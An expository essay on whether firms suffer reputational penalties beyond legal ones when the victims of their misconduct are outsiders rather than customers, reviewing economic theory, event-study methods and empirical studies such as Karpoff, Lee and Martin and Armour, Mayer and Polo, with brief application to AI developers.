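# Whether reputational penalties depend on harm falling on a firm's own customers

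## Why would it matter who is harmed?

A company that breaks the law or injures people can lose money in two ways. The legal penalty is whatever courts and regulators make it pay in fines, damages, settlements and clean-up costs. The reputational penalty is the further fall in the firm's value when the people it does business with trust it less and offer it worse terms or go elsewhere. Economists have measured reputational penalties for decades, and they often find that the size of the penalty depends on who was harmed. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, cites five studies, published between 1993 and 2010, which conclude that reputational losses are significant only when the victim was dealing with the firm. This matters for developers of artificial intelligence, whose systems can harm many people who never bought anything from them.

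One firm might do $50 million of damage by selling faulty goods to its customers, while another does the same amount by letting a chemical run into a river, harming people downstream who have never heard of the company. Many people would think the polluter worse. Yet if the studies are right, only the seller of faulty goods loses much beyond its legal bill.

### What a reputation is worth

The explanation starts from a narrow definition. The financial economist Jonathan Karpoff treats a firm's reputation as the present value of the better terms it gets because its counterparties trust it. A counterparty is anyone who trades with the firm or works for it: customers, investors, lenders, suppliers, employees. Customers who trust a firm pay more or come back sooner, and lenders who trust it charge less interest. An outsider is someone the firm harms who has no dealings with it. (The vocabulary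 varies. Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, a draft chapter on corporate crime, confusingly call the counterparties "interested outsiders".)

Karpoff's sense of reputation differs from the usual one. A company can be unpopular with the general public and still have a valuable reputation in his sense, so long as its buyers expect the goods to work. Alexander and Arlen similarly argue that the reputational penalty for a criminal conviction depends on how the firm's trading partners respond, not on what the general public thinks of the firm.

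### How trust comes to have a price

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could keep a seller honest if no court would enforce its promises. In their model, sellers are identical, want only money, and "place no value on honesty per se". Before paying, buyers can check only that a product meets some minimum quality. They learn whether it is any better, such as whether an appliance's motor is quiet, after they take it home. But buyers talk to one another freely, so if a firm cheats one of them, nobody will buy its supposedly superior goods in the next period.

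The paper's main result is that this threat is not enough. Ordinary competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so a firm that makes good products honestly earns nothing beyond its costs. It therefore loses nothing if all its future sales disappear, while selling one batch of shoddy goods at the price of good ones brings a profit, so every firm would cheat. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay more than the price of minimum quality, and nobody makes the better product.

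A price above cost rescues the market. Suppose it gives an honest firm a profit of H each period. At an interest rate of r per period, that stream is worth H/r today. A cheat makes one larger profit, C, worth C/(1 + r) today, and then loses its customers. Honesty pays when

H/r > C/(1 + r), or equivalently C/H < (1 + r)/r.

At 5 percent interest the right-hand side is 21, so the firm stays honest unless one round of cheating would bring in more than 21 times an honest period's profit. But a higher price also rewards the cheat, who collects it on every shoddy unit. Klein and Leffler show that a high enough price still keeps the firm honest under most cost conditions. At 5 percent interest, it is enough that a cheating firm could not expand its output by more than 20 times. They liken the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to have the promise kept.

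Profits like these attract new firms. The newcomers can't compete by cutting prices, because buyers take a low price as a sign of shoddy goods. Firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an advertising campaign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result by treating reputation as an asset that a firm must pay to build. The working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the price of a product of quality q as

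p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)],

where c(q) is the cost of making it and q₀ is the lowest quality on sale. Say a firm sells one item per period, a good item costs $100 to make, the worst permissible one costs $60, and interest is 10 percent. The price comes to $104. A firm that quietly switches to the $60 item makes $44 once and then leaves the market. A firm that stays honest makes $4 every period, and that stream, counting the current period, is also worth $44. At any lower price cheating would pay. At any higher price newcomers would pour in. A newcomer has no record, so it has to sell its first $100 item for $60, and a $4 premium in every later period is just enough to repay the $40 it lost.

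Even a firm's own customers can discipline it only under certain conditions. Both models depend on buyers finding out about poor quality, but Shapiro notes that some things, such as safety features, are hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers have only an even chance of observing the true quality in any period, the premium in his example has to double, from $4 to $8. Klein and Leffler add that when buyers can't tell which firm made a product, a bad batch reduces sales across the industry, and the firm responsible bears only part of the loss. And if everyone knows when a firm will close, no premium can keep it honest, because in its last period it has no future sales to lose.

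### Why the outsider drops out

Buyers in these models care about price and the quality of what they receive. If a firm saves money by poisoning a river, the quality of its product does not change, so a buyer who hears about the river has no reason to expect a worse product next time.

Suppose a firm earns an extra $10 million a year because its customers trust it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, its reputation is worth $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million. If the firm cheats its customers and permanently loses a fifth of that extra income, it loses $2 million a year, a reputational penalty of $20 million. (In Klein and Leffler's model, all the customers would leave and the firm would lose the whole $100 million, but real buyers learn of the cheating late or have nowhere better to go.) If the firm instead dumps waste on strangers and no customer leaves, the penalty is zero.

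Suppose also that either act would save the firm $15 million. Cheating the customers would then leave the firm $5 million worse off even if no regulator noticed, while dumping the waste would leave it $15 million better off unless legal penalties took away the gain.

Karpoff illustrates the point with an electroplating firm, which coats metal parts with a thin layer of another metal. The firm pollutes a river and harms fishermen. Its customers still get sound coatings, possibly at a lower price. The fishermen have good reason to be angry, but they cannot withdraw their business because they never bought any plating. Economists call a loss like theirs an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on people who are not party to it.

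Iacobucci separates deliberate punishment, or stigma, from a reputational sanction in the strict sense, which arises when people who might deal with the firm look after their own interests. Deliberate punishment suffers from a collective action problem. A manufacturer that drops a good plating supplier to teach it a lesson bears the whole cost of switching, while everyone along the river shares the benefit, so each manufacturer would rather leave the job to another. A manufacturer that switches because it fears bad parts doesn't have this problem. Iacobucci therefore thinks self-interest is the more plausible source of sanctions in commercial markets with many participants. This makes customers less likely to help the fishermen, since they could do so only through deliberate punishment.

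The polluter's share price may still fall because investors expect fines and lawsuits. That fall is part of the legal penalty, not the reputational one, and separating the two is a measurement problem.

### What misconduct may reveal about a firm

Even if the plating firm's customers don't care about fish, they may wonder what sort of company poisons a river. Iacobucci lists several things that a wrong can reveal. The wrongdoer may give little weight to the harm it does to others, prefer money now to money later, or find it unusually expensive to take care. These traits can come from a company's cost of capital, its technology or its managers' character, and none of them depends on who the victim was. A firm too short of cash to treat its waste may also be skimping on the plating, and a customer who reasons this way will leave purely out of self-interest.

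Alexander and Arlen apply similar reasoning to corporate crime. The facts of a crime may suggest that a firm's agents are untrustworthy or that senior managers failed to oversee them, and weak oversight could later hurt a lender or a customer. They argue that the reputational penalty depends partly on whether the crime harmed counterparties, but also on the quality of the firm's internal controls, whether managers took part, and what the firm did afterwards. A firm that dismisses the managers responsible and pays for better compliance may repair much of the damage to its reputation.

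In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers would learn nothing from a firm's dumping in a river, because they already assume that every firm wants only money and behaves well only where that is profitable. They would expect the firm to treat customers well because customers can leave, and to disregard harm to fishermen, who can't. Buyers could learn something useful about a firm's character from the dumping only if firms differed in character and the trait that led to the dumping also affected how the firm treated its customers.

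The wrong also has to distinguish the firm from others. In Iacobucci's model, firms differ in what it costs them to obey a law, and observers infer a firm's type from whether it obeys. Suppose that a firm known to be good earns $10 million, one known to be bad earns $6 million, and one of unknown type earns $8 million. If the expected fine is so low that every firm breaks the law, observers learn nothing from a violation, and the offender gives up at most the $2 million it could have gained by being recognized as good. If the fine is high enough that only good firms comply, observers infer that an offender is bad, and it loses $4 million. If the fine is so high that even bad firms comply, the reputational sanction falls back to $2 million at most. In the river example, dumping would do little damage to a plating firm's reputation if all its competitors dumped too.

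A conviction can be a poor guide to a firm's character. Alexander and Arlen point out that under US law a corporation is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employees are junior and disobeyed orders, and the firm had an effective compliance programme. Customers who look at the facts of such a case might reasonably think no worse of the firm.

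Iacobucci's model implicitly covers only wrongs against parties with whom the firm deals directly. Misrepresentation in securities markets fits the model, for example, while money laundering doesn't. Iacobucci takes studies that find no penalty for harm to third parties as support for the idea that wrongs reveal a firm's type. That interpretation is plausible if the trait revealed is something like a willingness to cheat partners, but much less so if it is general carelessness, which should worry customers whoever the victim was.

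Some customers may also care about strangers for their own sake. These customers are paying partly for plating done without polluting a river, so a plating firm that pollutes has sold them something worse than they thought.

### What each account predicts

These accounts agree about a firm that cheats its own customers. They part over outsiders.

| Account | If the firm cheats its customers | If the firm harms outsiders |
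| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust protects future business | A penalty that grows with the business at stake and with how easily customers can switch | No penalty beyond the legal one, however great the harm |
| Misconduct reveals character | A penalty, larger where the wrong sets the firm apart from others | A penalty where the facts reflect on management, and little where one employee broke the rules |
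| Customers care about strangers | A penalty | A penalty that grows with the harm and the publicity, if customers will pay to avoid it |

An average loss across many cases of harm to outsiders can't by itself show whether the future-business account is right. That account predicts an average near zero, but the same result could occur if most of the violations in the sample were accidents or common practice in the industry, and so revealed little about anyone's character. A clear loss counts against the future-business account only if the harm was confined to outsiders. A chemical leak that injures the plant's own workers, or shuts the plant and leaves customers without parts, also hurts counterparties. The most informative comparison would be between firms that harmed only outsiders but whose managers behaved differently, such as one where a valve failed and another where executives ordered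 the dumping and lied about it. If customers and lenders treat those two firms alike, it is hard to argue that they are judging character.

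## How is a reputational penalty measured?

Company accounts don't show what a reputation is worth, so economists estimate the reputational penalty from share prices. They first run an event study, which measures how far the share price moved on a piece of news compared with how it would normally have moved. They then use the residual method, which subtracts legal penalties and other direct costs from the loss in market value and counts the rest as the reputational penalty.

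Lost trust reduces a firm's income over many years, so adding up the losses directly would take a long time. Share prices allow an earlier estimate. They depend on what investors expect the firm to earn, so they should fall as soon as investors work out what the distrust will cost. This assumes, as MacKinlay (1997) states in a standard guide to the method, that prices in a rational market immediately reflect the effects of an event.

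### How far the news moved the price

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the firm's conduct. The usual way to allow for this is the market model, which predicts a share's return on an ordinary day from the return on the whole market:

normal return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. A share with a β of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2 percent when the market falls 1 percent. The other term, α, is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a stretch of trading before the news, called the estimation period. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used 260 trading days, ending two days before the announcement. According to EventStudyTools' *event study application blueprint*, published studies use 30 to 750 days, and the length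 makes little difference beyond about 100 days.

The abnormal return on day t is the part of the share's return that the market model does not predict:

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + β × Mₜ)

where Rₜ is the share's return that day and Mₜ is the market's. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news gives the cumulative abnormal return. For a window that runs from the day before the announcement (day −1) to the day after (day 1), it is

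CAR = AR₋₁ + AR₀ + AR₁.

Suppose a bank worth $10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.2, admits to selling customers unsuitable insurance. The day before the announcement, the market rises 0.5 percent and the bank's shares rise 0.2 percent, an abnormal return of −0.4 percent. On the day of the announcement, the market falls 1 percent and the shares fall 5 percent, an abnormal return of −3.8 percent. The next day, the market is flat and the shares fall another 0.6 percent. The abnormal returns over the three days total −4.8 percent, or a loss of $480 million.

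As Ekkayokkaya (2023) points out in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, the event date has to be the day the market first learns the news. The window should be as short as possible. A longer window would catch news that leaked early or that investors took time to digest, but it would also include unrelated news about the firm.

Short windows also limit the error from a bad model of normal returns. If the bank's true β is 1.5, the estimate of 1.2 overstates the loss by 0.3 percentage points on a day when the market falls 1 percent, and by 1.8 points, or $180 million, on a day when it falls 6 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that such errors grow in volatile markets and accumulate over long windows. They re-examined a study of firms with political connections during the 2008 financial crisis, when the market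 moved more than 6 percent on several of the days studied. The large benefit estimated with standard methods disappeared when they compared the connected firms with a portfolio of other shares chosen to match the firms' earlier returns. They conclude that standard methods remain reliable for short windows, provided the timing of the events is close to random.

### From market loss to reputational penalty

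Suppose the bank pays a $60 million fine and $100 million in compensation. The residual method gives

reputational penalty = loss in market value − fines − compensation − other direct costs
= $480 million − $60 million − $100 million = $320 million.

If a firm lied in its accounts, its share price was too high to begin with. The price would have fallen once investors saw the true figures, even if nobody had fined the firm or trusted it any less, so that part of the fall is also subtracted when measuring the reputational penalty.

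Karpoff's 2012 survey of research on corporate misconduct works through the case of Xerox, the copier maker, whose market value fell by $5.0 billion on news that it had misreported its finances. About $1.14 billion of this was the removal of value that the false accounts had created, and legal penalties took roughly another $0.5 billion. That leaves about $3.34 billion, two-thirds of the loss, as the reputational penalty. (The survey's text puts the inflated value at $1.039 billion, but its own start and end values differ by $1.139 billion, and the larger number is the one consistent with the remainder in its figure.)

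### The price of false accounts

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) is the best-known application of the method. It tracks all 585 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Department of Justice began between 1978 and 2002, following them until November 2005. The official penalties look mild. Regulators fined only 47 of the firms, and the median fine was $890,000. Class-action and similar shareholder lawsuits were more common, with 231 cases and an average settlement of $37.7 million.

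The firms' shares fell much further than these sums would explain. The 384 firms with both share prices and accounting data lost an average of 38 percent of their market value. Enforcement actions lasted more than 50 months on average, so Karpoff and colleagues calculated this loss by adding together the one-day abnormal returns on each date when news came out. They measured each abnormal return by subtracting the market's return from the share's, which is equivalent to using the market model with α set at zero and β at one. The largest fall usually came first, with shares dropping by an average of 25 percent on the day of the disclosure that attracted the SEC's attention, such as a restatement or an auditor's departure. They fell by 14 percent when firms announced an investigation and by 7 percent on regulators' own announcements.

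A slightly wrong β could hardly matter when the falls are this large and happen on single days scattered over 25 years. Dividing up the loss is harder. The table gives the split for all 384 firms and for the 194 that were still listed at the end of the process, or in November 2005 if their cases were still open.

| Part of the loss | All 384 firms, $ billion | Share | 194 survivors, $ billion | Share |
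| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction of inflated value | 37.4 | 24.5% | 21.9 | 19.0% |
| Fines and lawsuit settlements | 13.6 | 8.9% | 9.3 | 8.1% |
| Remainder, counted as lost reputation | 101.5 | 66.6% | 83.6 | 72.9% |
| Total | 152.5 | 100% | 114.8 | 100% |

Karpoff and colleagues report the legal share for all firms as 8.8 percent, but their dollar amounts give 8.9 percent. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 in lost reputation.

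The 38 percent average counts every firm equally, but the split pools all the firms' dollar losses, so the largest firms dominate it. The average loss was $397 million, while the median was only $21 million. If the split uses medians instead, the remainder rises to 92 percent of the loss, mainly because the correction of inflated value falls to 8 percent. Fines and settlements drop from 9 percent to zero.

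The correction for inflated value is the weakest estimate because nobody can observe what investors would have paid had they seen honest accounts. Karpoff and colleagues took each firm's largest annual write-off during the enforcement period and multiplied it by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. If a firm writes off $10 million of assets and similar firms trade at 1.5 times book value, the estimated inflation is $15 million. Many write-offs have nothing to do with fraud, so this method probably overstates the correction and understates the reputational penalty. When they used restated earnings instead for 47 of the later cases, the average reputational share was 72 percent, compared with 47 percent for the same firms under the main method.

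The estimate could also err in the other direction, and I think that error is more serious. False accounts can persuade investors that a firm is growing quickly. If a firm reports profits of $11 million, investors expecting growth might pay 20 times that, or $220 million. But suppose it actually earns $10 million and is an ordinary firm worth 15 times its profits, or $150 million. The proper correction is then $70 million. Applying the ordinary multiple to the $1 million of invented profit gives only $15 million, so the other $55 million would be counted as part of the reputational penalty.

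Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of market value to book value could change when the truth comes out. They report that raising the ratio by half still leaves a reputational penalty more than five times the legal one. By their dollar figures, the correction would have to be about 3.7 times their estimate for the reputational penalty to be zero.

Karpoff and colleagues' comparisons between firms fit more than one explanation of the remainder. It was a larger share of the loss at firms that spent on research or owned many intangible assets, though the statistical evidence for this was modest. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this pattern, because such firms depend on promises that are hard to write into contracts and so have more trust to lose. But the remainder was also a larger share at firms whose share price had risen most during the years of false accounts. Karpoff and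 colleagues take this as a sign of more serious misconduct, though investors giving up their hopes of growth would produce the same pattern. A large reputational penalty for false accounts still seems likely, but the two-thirds figure is a rough estimate.

### What the remainder can wrongly include or miss

The remainder includes any cost that a researcher fails to subtract, such as the loss of profit from the misconduct itself. If the bank was making $15 million a year from the unsuitable insurance and now has to stop, it loses income worth $150 million at a 10 percent discount rate. Nearly half of the $320 million remainder would then have nothing to do with trust. Armour and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether the remainder was larger for wrongs that had clearly made money. They found no significant difference, though they had only 25 cases to compare.

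The same problem can make harm to outsiders look as if it damaged a firm's reputation. A plating company that has to spend $3 million a year from now on to treat its waste loses $30 million of value on top of any fine. A researcher who subtracts only the fine would record a reputational penalty even if every customer stayed. Karpoff and colleagues also deliberately count managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls as lost reputation, and a firm can incur both without losing any customers.

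Legal penalties are hard to separate from reputational losses because investors react to the fines they expect, while researchers usually subtract the fines that firms eventually pay. If investors expect a bank to pay $200 million and it later settles for $50 million, the method wrongly attributes $150 million to reputation. If they expect too small a fine, the method understates the reputational loss. Karpoff and colleagues assume that these errors cancel out over many firms. Their data give this assumption some support, because shares fell by an average of 4.9 percent on the days when cases ended. Prices should have risen on those days if investors had generally expected larger penalties than the firms received.

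Early leaks make the measured loss too small. For example, misconduct might reduce a firm's value by $100 million, with $60 million due to fines and $40 million to lost trust. If rumours have already removed $70 million, the official announcement removes only the remaining $30 million. Subtracting the $60 million in fines from that loss gives a reputational penalty of minus $30 million, which wrongly implies that the scandal improved the firm's reputation. Armour and colleagues studied UK regulators that normally made a single announcement at the end of each case, but they still had to set aside 28 of 83 cases because the news was already public.

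Results for individual firms can therefore be strange. In the data on false accounts, the remainder was zero or negative for 78 of the 384 firms.

### Small samples and very large firms

An ordinary share might move by about 2 percent on a typical day in ways the market model cannot explain. Over three days, that noise has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percent (2 × √3), so a single firm's abnormal return would have to exceed roughly 6.8 percent to rule out chance at the usual 95 percent level. Averaging over 40 similar, unrelated cases lowers the threshold to about 1.1 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu accordingly treat estimates for single firms as case studies and consider the average over many firms the more natural target for research.

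When a study reports no significant penalty for harming outsiders, the true penalty may be zero, or the study may have too few cases to detect one. A sample that can detect only losses above 1.1 percent of firm value would miss a typical reputational penalty of $100 million among firms worth $10 billion each, because that is a loss of 1 percent.

For the largest companies, even a serious loss can be too small to detect in the share price. At a market value of $2 trillion, the 6.8 percent threshold for a single firm is $136 billion. An incident that cost such a firm $5 billion in lost business would lower its share price by 0.25 percent, far less than it might move in an afternoon without news.

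### Firms without traded shares

This method does not work for a company whose shares do not trade, because daily prices are needed to estimate the normal return and add up the abnormal returns. Investors value a private company when it raises money, but months may pass between funding rounds. The change in value between rounds then combines any effect of an incident with the effects of new products, competitors' progress and changes in investors' enthusiasm for the whole industry.

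Event studies need publicly traded shares, so until recently they could not be used for some of the most important AI developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still had no publicly traded shares in June 2026, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. It had just filed preliminary paperwork for a listing but had not decided on the timing, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. A developer could still lose customers or pay more for loans after an incident before its listing, but researchers would have to look directly for cancelled contracts and worse loan terms.

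Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, the shares reached $114.99 that day, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and had dropped to about $95 by mid-afternoon. That drop was worth more than $300 billion. Researchers will not have the 100 days of past prices for a market model until the spring of 2027. Until then, they could subtract the market's return from the share's return, as Karpoff and colleagues did, but with a share this volatile they could detect only an enormous loss.

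## How much more do firms lose when the victims are customers or investors?

The clearest comparison comes from Armour and colleagues' study of companies that UK financial regulators punished between January 2001 and January 2011. When a company had harmed its own customers or investors, its shares fell by an average of 2.62 percent over the three days around the announcement, a loss several times larger than the fines and compensation. When it had harmed outsiders, its shares rose by 0.24 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

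Older American studies also found that firms lose more when the victims are customers or investors, and a few researchers have looked beyond share prices to check whether customers left. The difference is probably real, but its size is much less certain, and few of the British cases involved an outsider who was clearly harmed.

### One announcement per case

In the United States, news of corporate misconduct usually comes out in pieces over several years, as it did in the false-accounting cases. In Britain, investors used to learn about an offence and its full legal cost on the same day. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks, insurers and financial markets until 2013, normally kept an investigation secret until it had finished and issued a "final notice" giving the facts, the fine and any compensation. It published a notice even when a firm settled, as most did in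 the hope of a lighter penalty. Shareholder lawsuits hardly ever followed, because British law lacked the procedures that make class actions practical. The London Stock Exchange, which policed its own junior market for small companies, also disclosed nothing until a case was over.

Armour and colleagues collected all 341 enforcement announcements from the period, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then removed

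- 28 cases that were already public, through press speculation, the company's own disclosure, an early FSA statement or action in another country
- 7 in which the regulator promised customers compensation without giving the amount
- 3 in which the company had changed owners during the investigation
- 5 in which other news about the company appeared within a day of the announcement.

That left 40 cases, 37 from the FSA and 3 from the stock exchange. Of the companies, 29 were financial firms.

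In 26 of the 40 cases, the victims were customers or investors. Ten involved mis-selling, often of investment policies that were supposed to pay off a customer's mortgage. Two involved misleading advertisements, and six involved companies that were slow to tell the stock market important news. The other eight included J.P. Morgan's failure to keep clients' money separate from its own.

The remaining 14 cases harmed either outsiders or no one. Seven were failures to report share trades properly and four were lapses in controls against money laundering. The last three included a £6.4 million fine for Deutsche Bank, whose trading had moved the share price of the truck maker Scania.

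### A gap of nearly three percentage points

All amounts in the table are averages, as a percentage of the company's market value.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of cases | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 | −1.68 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Reputational loss | 2.31 | none (a gain of 0.43) | 1.41 |

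Legal costs account for almost none of the gap. Companies that had harmed customers or investors paid 0.31 percent of their value in fines and compensation, against 0.19 percent for the others. Those costs differed by 0.12 percentage points, while the share-price reactions differed by 2.86. The fall in share prices didn't reverse in the following ten days, as it might have if investors had simply panicked.

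Dropping more than half of the 83 cases could have distorted the result, so Armour and colleagues put most of them back in stages. For cases that had leaked, they summed the share-price reactions on the day of the leak and the day of the announcement.

| Sample | Return when customers or investors were harmed | Return when outsiders were harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 main cases | −2.62% (26 cases) | +0.24% (14 cases) |
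| 51, adding 11 leaked cases | −2.25% (35) | about zero (16) |
| 63, adding cases with unclear compensation or other news | −2.09% (45) | +0.14% (18) |
| 80, adding cases with both problems | −1.32% (57) | +0.12% (23) |

The average loss in customer and investor cases halves as the data get messier, and in the two largest samples it is not statistically significant in an ordinary test of the average. A rank test, which a few extreme companies can't dominate, still shows a clear tendency for these shares to fall. When the victims are outsiders, the loss stays close to zero in every sample.

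Even in the main sample, the size of the loss is uncertain. The 95 percent range implied by the test statistics for the 26 companies runs from a reputational loss of about 4.8 percent to a gain of 0.1 percent. The rank test again gives much stronger evidence of a loss, so it is fairly safe to conclude that these companies usually lost more than their legal costs, but the estimate of 2.31 percent is much less certain.

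### Nine times the fines, or five?

The study's best-known finding is that reputational losses were "nearly nine times the size of fines". This matches its averages, which are 1.41 percent for reputational losses and 0.15 percent for fines. But the paper's conclusion describes losses as about nine times "the fines and compensation paid", which doesn't match its tables. Fines and compensation together averaged 0.27 percent, so the correct multiple is about five.

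Compensation makes such a difference because it was often far larger than the fine. Abbey Life, a subsidiary of Lloyds, paid a £1 million fine for mis-selling mortgage policies and £140 million in compensation. The amounts that Armour and colleagues list for the 26 customer and investor cases add up to about £51 million in fines and £230 million in compensation. Both are legal penalties, so five, the figure that counts both, is better for comparing reputational losses with legal penalties.

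The multiple of five combines two very different groups. The reputational loss was about 7.5 times the fines and compensation when customers or investors were harmed, and zero when outsiders were harmed. The first figure is close to the ratio of "over 7.5" that Karpoff and colleagues found for American companies that had published false accounts.

The table puts the average fine in the outsider cases at 0.19 percent of company value, which looks far too high. The 14 fines averaged £1.6 million, which is 0.19 percent of a company worth about £830 million. But none of the 14 companies was small, and they included HSBC, Barclays, UBS and Berkshire Hathaway. Correcting the percentage would hardly change the reputational losses, but it would raise the ratio of losses to fines well above nine.

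Ratios like these are unstable because the legal penalties were so small. The median payment was 0.01 percent of market value. *The Times* described FSA fines in 2009 as "a footling expense", which was accurate for most of these companies. With penalties this small, a few large payments or one data error can change the ratio a great deal, so the loss as a share of market value is more useful.

### What 14 cases can show

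Fourteen cases are too few to establish that the penalty for harming outsiders is zero. The reported test statistics are compatible with a reputational loss of up to about 1.8 percent. A separate regression in the same paper implies less noise, but a loss of around 1 percent would still be hard to rule out. For a company of the sample's median size (£19 billion), a 1 percent loss is £190 million, more than a hundred times the average fine in these cases. The evidence is therefore against a penalty as large as the one for harming customers, but the tests could easily have missed a smaller one.

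The two groups of companies also differed in size and industry. All 14 companies in the outsider cases were large financial groups. The customer and investor cases included some of those too, but also Land of Leather, a furniture retailer fined over its insurance sales, and several small companies such as Subsea Resources. Small companies tended to lose a larger share of their value. Armour and colleagues estimated that a company ten times as large as another lost about 0.9 percentage points less, perhaps because investors already knew more about it. When they allowed for company size, the amount paid, the industry and whether the announcement came after June 2007, the gap between the two groups shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5. It was still statistically significant, but 40 cases is a small sample for separating the effects of so many factors.

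I worry more about the nature of the offences. Half of the outsider cases were failures to report trades. Regulators need those reports to detect market abuse, but a bank that files them badly may not have injured anyone, whereas a customer with an unsuitable mortgage policy has plainly lost money. The comparison therefore mixes up who was harmed with whether anyone was seriously harmed. Investors might have ignored the reporting failures even if they had affected customers.

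Reporting failures were also common. The FSA fined Barclays for them in September 2009, Credit Suisse and a Nomura subsidiary in April 2010, and Société Générale that August. If large banks were all making the same mistake, Iacobucci's model would predict a small reputational penalty whoever the victims were.

Some of the classifications are also debatable. Armour and colleagues counted control failures in one of Toronto Dominion Bank's trading books as harm to customers or investors, but counted those in how Nomura valued its trading books as harm to outsiders. The Deutsche Bank case is hard to classify for a different reason. The bank was collecting bids from investors for Scania shares, and its trading kept potential buyers, who were arguably dealing with the bank, from understanding the real supply and demand.

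In a column on the study, Armour and colleagues gave tax evasion and environmental crime as examples of wrongs for which reputation does not add to the regulator's penalty, but their sample contained no environmental crimes. What happens to a bank that files poor trade reports is weak evidence of what happens when a factory poisons a town, or when outsiders suffer any other serious and visible harm.

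### The American comparisons

In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, Karpoff and Lott (1993) studied share prices after the first press reports that a company was suspected of fraud. When the alleged victims were private parties, the company lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, according to a University of Washington article about the research. Fines, restitution and other legal costs made up only 5.5 percent of that, or about $3.3 million. Karpoff and Lott attributed the remaining $57.5 million to lost future sales or higher costs.

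In *Understanding the Penalties Associated with Corporate Misconduct*, Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs (2009) examined how allegations of misconduct affected companies' profits as well as their share prices. They measured profitability by reported earnings and analysts' forecasts, and risk by how much the share price moved and how much analysts disagreed. Earnings fell and risk rose after the allegations, although the results depended somewhat on the measures used.

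The rise in risk can reduce a company's value further. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year and investors require a return of 10 percent, so it is worth $100 million. If its earnings fall by 2 percent and the required return rises to 10.2 percent, its value drops to about $96 million. About half of the loss comes from the lower earnings and half from the higher required return.

Both studies also covered misconduct that harmed people who did not deal with the firm. According to Armour and colleagues' summary, the losses in those cases were small and statistically insignificant. Alexander (1999), in *On the nature of the reputational penalty for corporate crime*, examined federal crimes by public corporations and found a similar difference in reports of what customers did afterwards.

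These studies have the same weakness as the British one, because different victims usually go with different offences. A working paper on foreign bribery, *Bribery Business as Usual*, gets closer to holding the offence constant. Bribery mainly harms rival bidders and the public in the country where the company pays the bribe. But US authorities often also charge the company with misstating its accounts, which makes its investors victims too. Share prices fell by an average of 5.66 percent in one day when the charges included misstating accounts, and by 1.15 percent when they did not.

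The comparison is still imperfect, because the cases with accounting charges were probably more serious in other ways. Their fines averaged $57.67 million, compared with $4.28 million in the other cases. The 1.15 percent also includes expected fines and the profits on contracts that the company could no longer win by paying bribes, so it isn't a reputational penalty for harming outsiders. Even so, much of the apparent punishment for bribery seems to be punishment for misleading investors.

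### Recalls, advertisements, crashes and breaches

Several other studies look only at harm to customers. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied product recalls, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) studied air crashes, and Peltzman (1981) studied false-advertising charges. All three found losses in market value beyond the direct costs. In Mitchell and Maloney's study, airlines lost value only when a crash was their own fault. Passengers died either way, so investors must have been responding to what the crash implied about the airline's future safety.

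Data breaches can harm customers or outsiders, depending on the firm. A shop that leaks its customers' card numbers harms people who can shop elsewhere. A leak at a credit bureau mostly harms outsiders, because the bureau holds records on millions of people who never chose to deal with it. The British sample has one case near the boundary between the two groups, a £300,000 fine for a Capita subsidiary with poor controls against fraud on its clients' accounts. Armour and colleagues counted it as harm to customers.

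### Did the customers really leave?

Since the remainder in an event study can include costs other than lost trust, direct evidence that counterparties withdrew their business is valuable.

Alexander looked for press reports that customers had ended or suspended their dealings with a convicted company. As the theory predicts, such reports were more common when the crime had harmed customers than when it had harmed third parties. This finding doesn't depend on any estimate of normal share returns. Press reports are an incomplete record, though, because they are more likely to cover a big customer cancelling a contract than many small customers gradually leaving.

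Johnson, Xie and Yi (2014), in *Corporate fraud and the value of reputations in the product market*, followed the money more closely. They started with 2,645 securities class actions filed between 1996 and 2009 and picked out companies whose accounts identified a large customer. They matched each one with a company of similar size and profitability in the same industry that also had a large customer but had not been accused of fraud. This gave them 168 companies in each group. They then checked three things after the fraud came to light:

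- whether the relationship with the large customer ended
- whether that customer accounted for a smaller share of the company's sales
- whether the company accounted for a smaller share of what the customer spent on supplies.

Customers bought less from the accused companies, which also had to spend more on selling. The CFA Institute's summary of the study gives the average costs per company.

| Cost to the company | Average, $ million |
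| --- | --- |
| Government fines | 1.89 |
| Class-action settlements | 11.72 |
| Loss of value from lower sales | 104 |
| Loss of value from higher selling and administrative costs | 138 |

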